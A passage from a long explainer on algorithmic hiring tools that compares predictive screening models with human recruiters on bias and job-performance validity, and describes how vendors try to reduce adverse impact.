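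The yields from this method are much higher than those among real interviewees, partly because the models had to be far more selective, choosing about the top 6% of all applicants. The recruiters had interviewed few people with such high scores, so the estimates depend heavily on those few.

The third method relied on the firm's random assignment of applications to recruiters. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of generosity passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. If recruiters could detect hidden quality, the strict ones' interviewees should have done better, because they had passed a tougher screen. They did no better, which supports the assumption behind the second method.

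The researchers could then estimate outcomes for borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they happened to have a generous recruiter.

| Borderline applicants | Hired | Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Low score from the standard model | 5.6% | 13.9% |
| High score from the standard model | 8.5% | 4.5% |
| Low score from the exploring model | 6.3% | 6.9% |
| High score from the exploring model | 8.5% | 9.8% |

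High scorers did better under both models, but the differences of two or three percentage points could be due to chance. The higher share of Black and Hispanic applicants among the exploring model's high scorers could also be due to chance. Only the standard model's drop from 13.9% to 4.5% is clearly too large to be due to chance.

All three methods give results in the same direction, and the first provides good evidence that the models ranked interviewees better than the recruiters' preferences did. The claim that the exploring model would nearly triple the yield is less certain because it comes from the second method alone.

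### Hiding race and sex, or setting a quota

The main models used race and sex directly, which is legally risky, so Li and colleagues reran the exploring model without using race, ethnicity or gender in the predictions or the bonus. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 14% of its picks, down from 24% but still above the recruiters' 9.4%. The estimated yield fell only slightly.

The largest change was for Asian applicants, whose share rose from 43% to 63%, while the share of white applicants fell from 33% to 23%. Most applicants were Asian, so when the model had ethnicity as an input, it treated being Asian as a common feature and gave these applicants smaller bonuses. When ethnicity was removed, their less common education and work histories made them look more unusual. The original model had also given Asian applicants less credit than others for attending a highly ranked school, which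 the blind model couldn't do. The blind model still had features related to ethnicity, such as where applicants had studied.

The researchers also tried the standard model with a quota that made its picks roughly match the applicant pool by race. The estimated yield fell to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. The size of the fall is surprising because the quota moved only about one in six interviews from one racial group to another overall. Even if the firm had hired nobody from those interviews, the yield should have stayed near 27%, provided the people who lost their places were typical. The timing of the quota probably mattered more than the number of interviews it moved. The researchers applied it to every batch of 100 applicants, which had about six interviews, so the model had to pick one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch even when the best ones arrived together. A quota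 over a whole year might reduce the yield much less.

### What the study leaves open

The study covers one firm that was hiring graduates for professional jobs. Neither model chose real interviewees, which also limited what the models could learn. If the exploring model selected 50 theatre majors and recruiters had interviewed five of them, the researchers could add only those five outcomes to its data. Its estimates for theatre majors would then stay uncertain for longer than in real use, and it would keep giving those applicants bonuses. If the five were unusually good in ways the data missed, the model would also overestimate the other 45.

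Neither model showed clear signs of learning over the 16 months. The share of Black and Hispanic applicants among the exploring model's picks didn't decline, which may mean that those applicants did well enough for the model to keep selecting from their groups, or that it received too few outcomes to change its estimates. To see how the models might learn with better data, Li and colleagues ran simulations in which the share of interviewed Black applicants whom the firm would hire rose steadily to 100%. The exploring model detected the improvement much sooner than the standard one, which rarely picked Black applicants and so got little data on them. When the researchers simulated a decline instead, the exploring model selected far fewer minority applicants. An increase in a group's share of the model's picks therefore lasts only if the firm keeps hiring people from that group.

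Applicants who are likely to be hired might not perform well in the job. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings, too few to train a model on. Among 180 hires with ratings, those whom recruiters were more likely to choose were less likely to get the top rating. The main models' scores showed no clear relationship with ratings. All 180 had passed the firm's selection, and looking only at people who were selected can hide or distort a link between scores and performance, a problem known as range restriction.

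Applicants might also behave differently once a model is in use. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the case where publishing a model changes the people it evaluates and the decision-maker sees outcomes only for those it accepts. Li and colleagues note that if many firms explored, they might end up competing for the same overlooked applicants.

The best real-world evidence that exploration can help comes from an experiment that didn't use a predictive model. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) hired 952 randomly chosen workers through an online marketplace and posted public evaluations of their work. Being hired and receiving a more detailed evaluation both improved workers' later employment. Under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the market as a whole exceeded the cost.

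However, an employer that tries an unfamiliar applicant may not receive those benefits. Pallais argues that when a worker's record is public, the worker gains from it, so firms hire too few inexperienced people. The employer pays for the interview and training, and the applicant can take a good record elsewhere. This may be one reason Li and colleagues found no firm using an exploring model to hire.

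## Are the models more biased than recruiters?

Recruiters have flaws too, so deciding whether to use a model requires comparing it with the process it would replace, on the same applicants. Suppose recruiters interview 10% of applicants who have no work experience, and a model would select 15% of them. The model's weights might include a heavy penalty for inexperience, yet inexperienced applicants would do better under the model. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, shows that one can't tell from a model's weights alone whom it helps, because that also depends on how recruiters treated the same people.

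### The human baseline

Researchers usually measure hiring discrimination by sending employers fictitious applications that differ in details such as the applicant's name. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies. Each job received four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair.

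Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, so the rates were roughly 23% for applicants with Black names and 25% for the others. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the names caused the gap. Yet the impact ratio was about 0.92, above the 0.8 threshold. A hiring process can therefore discriminate and still satisfy the four-fifths rule, the test that vendors advertise.

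Discrimination also varied widely between companies. The most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the researchers identified 23 companies that very probably discriminated against Black applicants. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Cowgill and Perkowski (2024), in *Delegation in Hiring*, also found that callbacks for Black and female candidates varied widely between employers.

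These results are for employers, some of which may have used screening software. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little between the outside systems that run companies' application websites, so software probably doesn't explain why some companies discriminated more than others. Earlier experiments typically found larger proportional gaps, perhaps because very large employers discriminate less than small ones.

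### A model that overruled recruiters

Cowgill's field experiment took place at a large company hiring software engineers in one location. The company had trained a model on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years to predict whether an applicant would receive a job offer. The features covered education, work history, skills and the words on the résumé, generally without names or demographic data. Applicants whom nobody had interviewed counted as failures, which is one way training can pass on recruiters' prejudice.

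Over about a year, the model scored about 40,000 new applications and flagged about 800 people with at least a 10% estimated chance of an offer. Half of them, chosen at random, automatically got an interview. Recruiters screened the other half as usual. The interviewers and candidates didn't know about the experiment.

Recruiters working without the model interviewed about half of the candidates it flagged, and another 20% or so withdrew. Recruiters would have rejected the remaining 30%, most often for a lack of qualifications. When these candidates got interviews anyway, 37% passed and received an offer, and about 87% of those accepted.

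Cowgill reports that candidates whom only the model had chosen were 14% more likely to pass the interview than those whom both the model and the recruiters had chosen, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they also added and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more lines of code per day, though this is a crude measure of a programmer's work.

The model increased hiring of women, racial minorities and graduates of less elite colleges. It also helped candidates who lacked a referral, a previous job or experience at a competitor. Interviewers rated its picks about the same as the recruiters' picks on general aptitude but higher on leadership and cultural fit, qualities many people would expect a recruiter to judge better than a computer.

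These results come from a small sample. If about 400 candidates had a guaranteed interview, 30% of them is 120 people, which implies about 44 offers and fewer than 40 hires. The 37% pass rate therefore has a margin of error of at least nine points. Cowgill's March 2020 draft leaves blank the comparison with candidates whom only the recruiters chose, which would be the most direct test of the model against the recruiters. Cowgill still listed the study as a working paper in November 2023.

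### How inconsistent recruiters can help a model

In Cowgill's theory of the result, recruiters' inconsistency works like an accidental experiment. Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. The stronger type passes 60% of interviews and the weaker type 30%, but recruiters prefer the weaker type, perhaps because those candidates went to more famous colleges. Sometimes a recruiter's mood, or a change of recruiter, leads to the other choice. The records show only who got an offer.

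If recruiters pick the stronger type in a share q of cases, a model trained on these records estimates:

- stronger type: q × 0.6
- weaker type: (1 − q) × 0.3

The model then always selects the type with the higher estimate.

| How often recruiters pick the stronger type | Model's estimate for the stronger type | Model's estimate for the weaker type | Recruiters' picks who pass | Model's picks who pass |
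|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.30 | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.24 | 36% | 30% |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.18 | 42% | 60% |

When recruiters are perfectly consistent, the model copies their bias. When their inconsistency, q, is 20%, the model does worse than they do because it never makes the occasional exceptions that let strong candidates through. At 40%, the training data include enough successes by these candidates that the model chooses them every time. The model switches from rejecting them to choosing them when q passes one third.

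In general, q must exceed p₀ ÷ (p₀ + p₁), where p₁ is the stronger type's pass rate and p₀ the weaker type's. If the weaker type passed 50% of interviews instead of 30%, recruiters would have to pick the stronger type more than 45% of the time. If both types were equally good, the threshold would be 50%, where recruiters favour neither. Inconsistency can therefore correct a bias against candidates who are better than the ones recruiters prefer, but not a bias against candidates who are just as good. This is why the model in the earlier example, with 400 suitable men and 400 suitable women, kept the recruiters' preference for men.

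The correction can fail for other reasons too. If interviewers wrongly failed half of the stronger candidates, the two types would have the same recorded pass rate, and the correction would fail however inconsistent the recruiters were. The theory also assumes that the records include everything useful that recruiters see. Cowgill suggests that recruiters may be inconsistent enough about college majors or grades for a model to learn from their exceptions, but that bias by race or gender may be too entrenched.

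A model trained on consistently biased recruiters will predict their past decisions very well, so it scores best on the usual accuracy tests where it corrects the least bias. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (2019), Cowgill adds that experts' decisions may be poor training data if the experts are too consistent. Once a model replaces recruiters, it also removes the variation in decisions that its next version would need.

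The experiment fits the theory, since the largest gains came from candidates whom recruiters seldom chose but judged inconsistently.

### Recruiters and a matching model in Denmark

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) found a model that was more skewed than the recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, they have first seen 100 recommendations from a model trained on candidates' responses to earlier contacts. They can ignore the recommendations, and they can't see candidates' names, photos or gender.

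The study covers 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. For each method, the researchers divided the share of available women it selected by the share of available men it selected. For automatic matching, they treated the model's top recommendations as its selections, taking as many as the number of candidates recruiters had contacted for that vacancy.

| Method | Vacancies | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
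|---|---|---|
| Recruiters searching alone | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Automatic matching | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations | 37,070 | 0.854 |
| – people they contacted from the list | | 0.791 |
| – people they then found themselves | | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model may have learned from data collected when recruiters could still see names and photos. They conclude that people and the model working together gave the fairest results.

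That conclusion is weaker than it looks because recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often according to the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The model's own ratio was 0.710 on the vacancies where they looked at the list, which implies about 0.68 on those where they skipped it. The two sets of vacancies therefore differed by about 0.03 before recruiters contacted anyone, which could account for much of the 0.04 difference between recruiters with and without the list. It is safer to conclude that recruiters contacted relatively more women than the model would have, whether or not they used its list.

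The ratios also compare all women and men with a CV online, whatever their occupation. If more vacancies are in trades where most workers are men, the ratio will be below 1 even if everyone chooses fairly. But occupation doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because recruiters contacted women at a higher rate than men in only 13 of 87 job categories.

Human review doesn't always correct a model. Cowgill's recruiters agreed with 60% of the model's picks when they judged them independently, but with 85% once they knew its recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI tools that favoured candidates of particular races. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) reports that people followed biased recommendations up to 90% of the time.

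The same deference can reduce bias if the tool is fairer than the people using it. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) found in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* that evaluators rated women lower than men, and that showing evaluators the candidates' AI scores closed the gap. The Jobindex recruiters may have stayed more independent because they usually went on to search for candidates themselves.

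### Job tests in shops

An older study shows that a tool can score minority applicants lower without reducing the number who get hired. Autor and Scarborough (2004), in *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, followed 1,363 stores of a US retail chain as they introduced a computerized personality test between June 1999 and June 2000. Managers had previously used a paper form and an interview. The stores got the test at different times, so the researchers could compare stores that had it with stores that didn't have it yet. Scarborough worked for the test's vendor.

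The test gave each applicant a green, yellow or red rating, and the chain strongly discouraged managers from hiring anyone rated red. Minority applicants scored lower on average. Yet the racial mix of new hires didn't change, and people hired with the test stayed 10–12% longer, with large gains for both minority and white workers.

Autor and Scarborough argue that the effect of a test depends on how its bias compares with that of the judgement it supplements. If managers' interviews had already led them to rate minority applicants lower by as much as the test did, the test gave them no new reason to prefer one group and only helped them choose better people within each group. The racial mix would also stay the same if the managers and the test were equally biased, so the unchanged mix doesn't prove that either was fair. Autor and Scarborough used a simulation to argue that both probably were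 fair, but they measured success by length of stay, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

### Scoring the same interviews

In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues tested a commercial model trained on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews. They advertised three technology jobs in the United States, and 1,019 applicants completed recorded interviews. The model scored the transcripts, and four professional recruiters scored the recordings by the same criteria.

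| | Everyone interviewed | Recruiters' top 25% | Model's top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 63% | 48% |
| Underrepresented racial minorities | 32% | 30% | 37% |

The model shortlisted more women and minority applicants than the recruiters did, but that doesn't necessarily make it less biased. The recruiters selected women at about 0.84 times the rate of men, while the model selected men at about 0.65 times the rate of women, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The gap may be because the women gave better answers. In the model's favour, its scores were better than the recruiters' at predicting who would have a new job or role a year later, though that outcome also reflects other employers' choices.

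A comparison of scores leaves out applicants who never complete the interview. In the same study, only 40% of applicants invited to a recorded interview completed it, compared with 68% of those invited to a live one. Women were about five percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. Whether applicants expected a person or a model to score them made little difference, so the recorded format itself seems to have put them off. An employer that buys recorded interviews along with the scoring model could therefore lose a larger share of women than men before the model scores anyone.

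### Which baseline is fair?

Vendors argue that human hiring is just as subjective and that critics therefore hold models to a standard no recruiter meets. Avery and colleagues' study supports the point. Recruiters' scores drifted with the time of day, and their rating of a candidate's first answer strongly predicted their ratings of the rest. Upturn (2018) called human hiring a "poor baseline" that some tools might improve on. Cowgill goes further, arguing that it is unrealistic to compare models with perfection. In the theory above, a model would be certain to learn the true difference between candidates only if recruiters had chosen people at random.

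Critics reply that one model applies its error to every applicant. Among the companies that Kline and colleagues tested, those that favoured men offset those that favoured women, and a Black applicant could avoid the worst employers by applying elsewhere. If all 108 companies bought the same slightly biased model, their biases would no longer offset each other, and applicants could not avoid the bias by applying to another of these companies. Bommasani and colleagues found that rejections in Kline and colleagues' data looked independent across employers, but rejections by a single vendor's models did not.

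Consistency isn't harmful in itself, though. Kline and colleagues found much smaller racial gaps at companies that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers than at those where many separate offices made contact. One model is also easier to correct than thousands of managers. An employer can reasonably judge a tool against its own recruiters, but a regulator also has to consider how many other employers use it. A model that is a little fairer than the average recruiter could still leave some people worse off if it rejects them at every employer that uses it.

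### Why the results differ

Whether a model is more biased than recruiters depends a lot on which recruiters it replaces. Recruiters at Jobindex viewed an average of 106 CVs per vacancy without seeing anyone's gender, and their choices became more balanced as they looked more closely. When they searched alone, the ratio was 0.69 for the people whose CVs they opened and 0.81 for those they contacted. A model has less to improve on with these recruiters than with recruiters who reject most applicants after a glance.

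The training labels also matter. Cowgill's model learned from offers that followed real interviews, so a candidate whom recruiters undervalued could still count as a success in the data. The Jobindex model learned from candidates' responses, which are little evidence of whether recruiters had overlooked better people.

The answer can also differ by group. Li and colleagues' standard model picked more women than the recruiters had, but fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

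An employer can compare its model with its recruiters by having both screen the same applicants, then interviewing a random sample of those whom only one would accept, without telling the interviewers which one it was. Applicants whom both would accept or both would reject don't help show which is better.

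## Do the scores predict job performance?

A tool that passes fewer women than men is easier to defend, in court and elsewhere, if its high scorers do the job better. Validity matters to applicants too, because employers who rely on a score unrelated to performance reject people for no good reason.

### What a validity coefficient means

Psychologists usually report criterion validity as a correlation between scores and some measure of performance. The correlation, r, is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. If both follow bell curves, the share of above-median scorers who also perform above the median is:

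share = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

| Correlation | Above-median scorers who perform above the median | Average performance of the top-scoring tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50th percentile |
| 0.1 | 53% | 57th |
| 0.2 | 56% | 64th |
| 0.3 | 60% | 70th |
| 0.5 | 67% | 81st |

Scores that have a correlation of 0.3 with job performance are a weak guide to how any one applicant will perform, since 40% of the people in the top half of the scores perform below the median. The scores can still be valuable to an employer that hires only the top-scoring tenth. An employer that has to hire half its applicants gains much less, because its hires' average performance would be only at the 59th percentile of all applicants.

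### Checking only the people an employer hired

Validity studies face the range restriction mentioned earlier because performance records exist only for people the employer hired. If the employer used the score to choose them, their scores will all be fairly high, and the correlation between score and performance will be lower among them than among all applicants. A correlation of 0.30 among applicants would fall to 0.19 among those hired if the employer took the top half by score, and to 0.13 if it took the top tenth. A vendor can therefore fairly object that the client's use of the scores makes the tool look less predictive than it is.

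Formulas can correct for this effect, but they need the spread of scores among applicants, which many studies don't report. Researchers who combined studies usually borrowed the figure from the few that did. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that this had inflated the results. Many of the studies tested current employees, whom the employer had hired by some other method. Choosing people by interview barely narrows their range of scores on a puzzle test, unless the interview and the test measure nearly the same thing.

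Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 estimate for cognitive tests, the best known, started from an observed correlation of 0.28. Correcting for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. Sackett and colleagues calculated that the second correction could be right only if employers' original hiring methods had correlated with the test at 0.80 or more. The highest correlations they could find between different hiring methods were around 0.50.

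| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (set questions and scoring) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Background questionnaire, weights fitted to data | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Not every change comes from range restriction. The work-sample figure, for example, fell because newer studies found weaker results.

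The background questionnaire is the older method most similar to the models covered here, because its designers chose the weights by finding which answers went with good performance. Questionnaires that experts scored by judgement predicted performance less well, at only 0.22, and the gap remained in 18 studies that scored the same questions both ways. Fitting weights to outcomes can therefore work well.

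Critics of the 2022 revision argue that current employees' scores often vary less than applicants', however they were hired, because poor performers leave and good ones get promoted. *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, a reply to one group of critics, endorses correcting for this difference when researchers have the information they need. The dispute is mostly about what to do without that information. A client has reason to ask whether a vendor's figure includes corrections, since 0.28 and 0.51 came from the same data.

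### Machine-scored video interviews

The most detailed public evidence on a commercial tool comes from its vendor, HireVue. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, has five authors, four of whom worked for the company. It describes models built to score 15 competencies, such as adaptability and composure, from transcripts of applicants' recorded answers. The models excluded nonverbal behaviour, partly because earlier research had found wider gaps between groups when models included it.

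The labels came from 30 trained raters, who watched real applicants' answers and scored them from 1 to 5. For adaptability, the researchers had 2,829 rated answers and 9,175 features, most of them individual words. A model with more features than examples can fit its training data almost perfectly, so the researchers tested their models on answers left out of training. They split the answers into ten parts, trained a model on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until they had tested on every part. The models' scores correlated with the raters' at 0.66 on average.

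That result shows that the models can imitate trained interviewers, but not that the interviewers could spot good workers. To test that, Liff and colleagues compared scores with job performance at five US clients.

| Job | Measure of performance | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance sales, call centre | Revenue relative to marketing cost | 228 | 0.27 |
| Retail call centre | Quality score, partly from supervisors | 165 | 0.23 |
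| Insurance call centre | Customer satisfaction | 259 | 0.26 |
| Factory maintenance | Supervisor's rating | 292 | 0.20 |
| Insurance call centre | Supervisor's rating | 180 | 0.23 |

The average correlation between scores and performance was 0.24, without corrections. At that level, about 58% of above-median scorers would perform above the median. The models were trained on interview ratings rather than supervisors' ratings, so this test avoids the circular validation described earlier. Scores correlated at least as strongly with revenue and customer satisfaction as with supervisors' ratings.

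For comparison, the two meta-analyses of interviews that Sackett and colleagues relied on found uncorrected average correlations of 0.28 and 0.36 for human-scored structured interviews, and 0.21 and 0.13 for unstructured ones. Machine-scored interviews therefore seem to predict performance a little worse than structured interviews scored by people, but better than unstructured ones. The comparison is rough because range restriction may have lowered the machine's figure by an unknown amount.

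The evidence is also narrow. Four of the five samples came from call centres, and each was small. With 165 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.37. HireVue has many other clients, and these five may not be typical.

The 2026 study by Avery, Ip and colleagues, described earlier, is one of the few recent independent comparisons, but it tracked applicants' later job moves, not their job performance.

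### Would the same person get the same score twice?

A score that changes a lot between attempts can't predict much. Liff and colleagues checked how stable the scores were among people who had applied more than once and answered questions on the same competency, typically a week or two apart. The two scores correlated at 0.72 on average. With that correlation, about a quarter of the people in the top half on their first attempt would fall into the bottom half on their second.

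The least stable model, for attitudes to safety, had a correlation of 0.51. At that level, about a third of them would move. The factory in the table assessed only this competency, with a single interview question, so an applicant there might have got a quite different score by thinking of a better example. But human interviewers may be no more consistent. Liff and colleagues cite research in which in-person interviews a year apart correlated at 0.26 to 0.30, although a year leaves more time for people to change.

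Stable scores can still measure something other than the intended competency. HireVue's scores for different competencies correlated with each other at 0.58 on average, and the communication score correlated with the others at 0.74. A client that orders a test of composure may therefore largely be measuring how well people talk about themselves. Language models may have the same problem. In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, a language model scored 117 people's written answers on four competencies, and the scores were also substantially correlated.

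### Personality scores and games

Outside researchers have had mixed results with personality scores. *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews* (Hickman, Tay and Woo, 2019) compared a ready-made tool's scores with self-ratings and observers' ratings. It found no evidence of validity for extraversion or conscientiousness. For neuroticism, the correlations ran in the opposite direction from what theory predicted, so an employer that used that score to avoid anxious applicants might have favoured them instead.

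Models that researchers built for interviews did better. *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, by Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, used three sets of mock interviews with 1,073 people in total. SIOP, the professional society for industrial psychologists, says in its *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022) Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* that the study provided some evidence of validity for models trained on observers' reports of personality. Liff and colleagues say these were about twice as accurate as models trained on people's descriptions of themselves. The 710 participants in *Beyond traditional interviews* also gave mock interviews. Volunteers in a mock interview don't start a job afterwards, so studies like these can test whether a model measures personality but not whether it picks good employees.

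Games have even less public evidence behind them. Leutner and colleagues (2021), in *The potential of game- and video-based assessments for social attributes*, noted that little research had examined whether games and video analysis could measure traits other than cognitive ability in hiring. Two of the four authors worked for HireVue, which sells such games. Raghavan and colleagues found no validation information for four of the six game vendors in the 2019 survey. Of the other two, Plum.io said it had validated its assessment, and pymetrics offered a small case study.

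### When managers overrule the score

A client might accept a weak score if its managers could correct the mistakes. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) tested whether managers could do this at 15 firms hiring for the same low-skilled service job. The hiring test's unnamed vendor supplied the data, and a Canadian public research council supported Hoffman.

The test was an online questionnaire on personality, cognitive and computer skills, and job scenarios. The vendor's algorithm weighted the answers by how well they had predicted earlier workers' performance, then rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

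The researchers mainly measured how long people stayed, which mattered because the median job lasted 99 days and began with weeks of paid training. Like Autor and Scarborough, they compared locations with and without the test, and they found that people hired with it stayed about 25% longer.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant in the same pool went without a job. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job for 6–7% less time. If managers overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people.

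That comparison has a weakness because the researchers couldn't see job offers. If every green applicant declined and a manager then hired a yellow one, the manager would seem to have overruled the test. It helps to look also at applicants whom managers passed over but who were hired there in a later month. Greens in this group stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, but only 4% longer than the yellows, a difference that could be due to chance.

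The test predicted how long hires would stay better than how fast they would work. The researchers had data on output per hour, such as calls handled or forms entered, for about a quarter of hires. Output didn't differ significantly between green, yellow and red hires, and overruling the test had no clear effect on it. The study therefore gives employers good reason to limit how often managers overrule the test if turnover is their main problem, at least in simple jobs that people do alone. Hoffman and colleagues caution that managers' judgement may be more useful in skilled work.

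### When a score works better for one group

A score can predict performance well overall and still be nearly useless for one group. Psychologists call it differential validity when a score ranks people less accurately in one group than in another. It differs from predictive bias, where scores are systematically too high or too low for a group.

Equal selection rates don't show how well the scores predict job performance in each group. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and 500 in each would be good at the job. The tool passes the top-scoring half of each group, so the impact ratio is 1.00. The correlation between scores and performance could still be 0.4 in group A and 0.1 in group B.

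| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the tool passes | 500 | 500 |
| Good workers among them | 315 | 266 |
| Good workers the tool rejects | 185 | 234 |

Choosing by coin toss would have found 250 good workers in each group, so the tool is barely better than chance for group B. The client will also notice that its group B hires do worse on average, and may blame the group rather than the tool. If the vendor retrains the model on those hires, the next version could give group B lower scores.

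This could happen if the training data included few people from group B, or if transcription software often misheard their accents. Comparing average scores wouldn't reveal it either. Liff and colleagues found that average scores at four clients differed by no more than 0.2 standard deviations between sexes or racial groups. That suggests selection rates would be similar, but it doesn't show how accurately the scores predict performance within each group.

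Measuring differential validity takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.3 from one of 0.1, a vendor would need performance records for about 360 people in each group. HireVue's largest client sample had 292 people across all groups. At the retail call centre, 15% of applicants were Hispanic. If the 165 people with performance records had the same mix, about 25 would be Hispanic. A correlation of 0.23 among 25 people could reflect a true value anywhere from −0.18 to 0.57.

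Range restriction can also create a false difference between groups. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.30 with job performance among applicants in both group A and group B. If an employer hires the top half of group A by score but only the top tenth of group B, the correlation among hires will be 0.19 for group A and 0.13 for group B.

### What vendors still keep private

HireVue's study covers general models that many clients can use. There is much less public evidence on custom assessments, some of which rely on data from only 50 employees. Pymetrics' small case study is far too little evidence to show that hundreds of separate models work.

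Even HireVue doesn't release its full list of questions, the transcripts or its clients' performance measures, although Liff and colleagues offer anonymized features and performance figures on request. Outsiders can use that data to check the statistics, but not to judge whether the questions were relevant or the clients' measures were fair.

The most useful figure a vendor could publish is the uncorrected correlation between scores and job performance for every client with performance data, including clients where the tool failed. Pooling similar jobs could also give the vendor enough people to report accuracy separately by race, sex and age. Without such figures, buyers have to rely on the examples a vendor chooses to show them. Fabris and colleagues concluded in 2025 that nobody yet knows which kinds of algorithmic hiring, if any, can be less biased and more beneficial to society than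 simpler methods.

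## How do vendors try to remove bias?

In the 2019 survey, every vendor that made a specific promise about bias promised that its tool would pass different groups at similar rates. Raghavan and colleagues trace this to the Uniform Guidelines, which require an employer to validate a selection procedure only if it has adverse impact. If a tool meets the four-fifths rule, the client therefore doesn't have to prove that its scores are valid, though it may still want proof for business reasons before paying for the tool.

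Of the 18 vendors, 15 mentioned bias, seven discussed adverse impact or legal compliance for their own products, and three (HireVue, PredictiveHire and pymetrics) cited the four-fifths rule. PredictiveHire's website claimed that "AI bias is testable, hence fixable." Koru said its test showed no bias against women or minority applicants to begin with. Others changed their models until the gaps between groups were small enough.

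The rule may soon lose its main federal source. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Rescission would not change Title VII or other agencies' use of the Guidelines, so vendors would still have reason to keep the gaps small.

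### Removing features and retesting

The method that Raghavan and colleagues saw at several vendors is a loop:

1. Fit the model to the labels as usual.
2. Score a test sample of people whose sex and race the vendor knows, and compare the groups' selection rates.
3. If an impact ratio is too low, find the features most closely tied to the protected trait, then remove them or reduce their weights.
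4. Fit the model again and repeat the test.

HireVue and pymetrics both said that this could reduce adverse impact a lot with little loss of accuracy. Neither explained on its website exactly how it chose the features. A later paper by five HireVue employees, Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, sets out one way to do it when a model has thousands of features. For each feature, the software divides the feature's contribution to the gap between two groups by its contribution to the predictions. In a linear model like the call-centre one, this simplifies to:

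ratio = ± (higher-scoring group's average − lower-scoring group's average) ÷ standard deviation

The averages and the standard deviation are the feature's, and the sign is that of its weight in the model. A large positive ratio means the feature widens the gap. With more than two groups, the software adds up the ratios for each pair of groups, giving more weight to the pairs with the widest gaps in scores. It then deletes the 100 features with the highest totals, fits a new model and starts again.

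The size of a feature's weight cancels out of this ratio. If groups differ equally in how often they use two words, a word that predicts performance well gets the same ratio as one that barely predicts it. Rottman and colleagues acknowledge that the method can delete features strongly related to performance.

### Training with a penalty

Rottman and colleagues' other method keeps every feature and changes what the computer minimizes when it fits the model:

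total cost = Σ (y − ŷ)² + α Σ w² + β Σ (Mₖ − M)²

- y is a person's label and ŷ is the model's score, so the first sum is the usual measure of how badly the scores fit the labels.
- w is the weight on a feature. The α term keeps the weights small so that the model doesn't fit chance patterns.
- Mₖ is the average score in group k and M is the average for everyone, so the last sum grows as the groups' averages move apart.
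- β sets how much the gaps count. At zero, the model ignores them.

In the call-centre table, suppose that A, C, D and E are men and the other four are women. Three of the men but only one of the women had an earlier call-centre job, while two of each passed the game. Leaving out the α term, a larger β changes the model like this:

| | Weight on earlier job | Weight on game | Men's average score minus women's | Applicant with experience who failed the game | Applicant without experience who passed |
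|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| β = 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| β = 16 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.38 | 3.13 | 3.38 |
| Earlier job removed | none | 1.0 | 0 | 2.75 | 3.75 |

The penalty reduces the weight on experience because the men and women differ in experience. Above β = 8, the applicant who passed the game ranks higher. Removing experience from the model closes the gap completely but discards the better predictor of ratings. With a penalty, the vendor can choose a weight between the original value and zero.

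### Balancing the training examples

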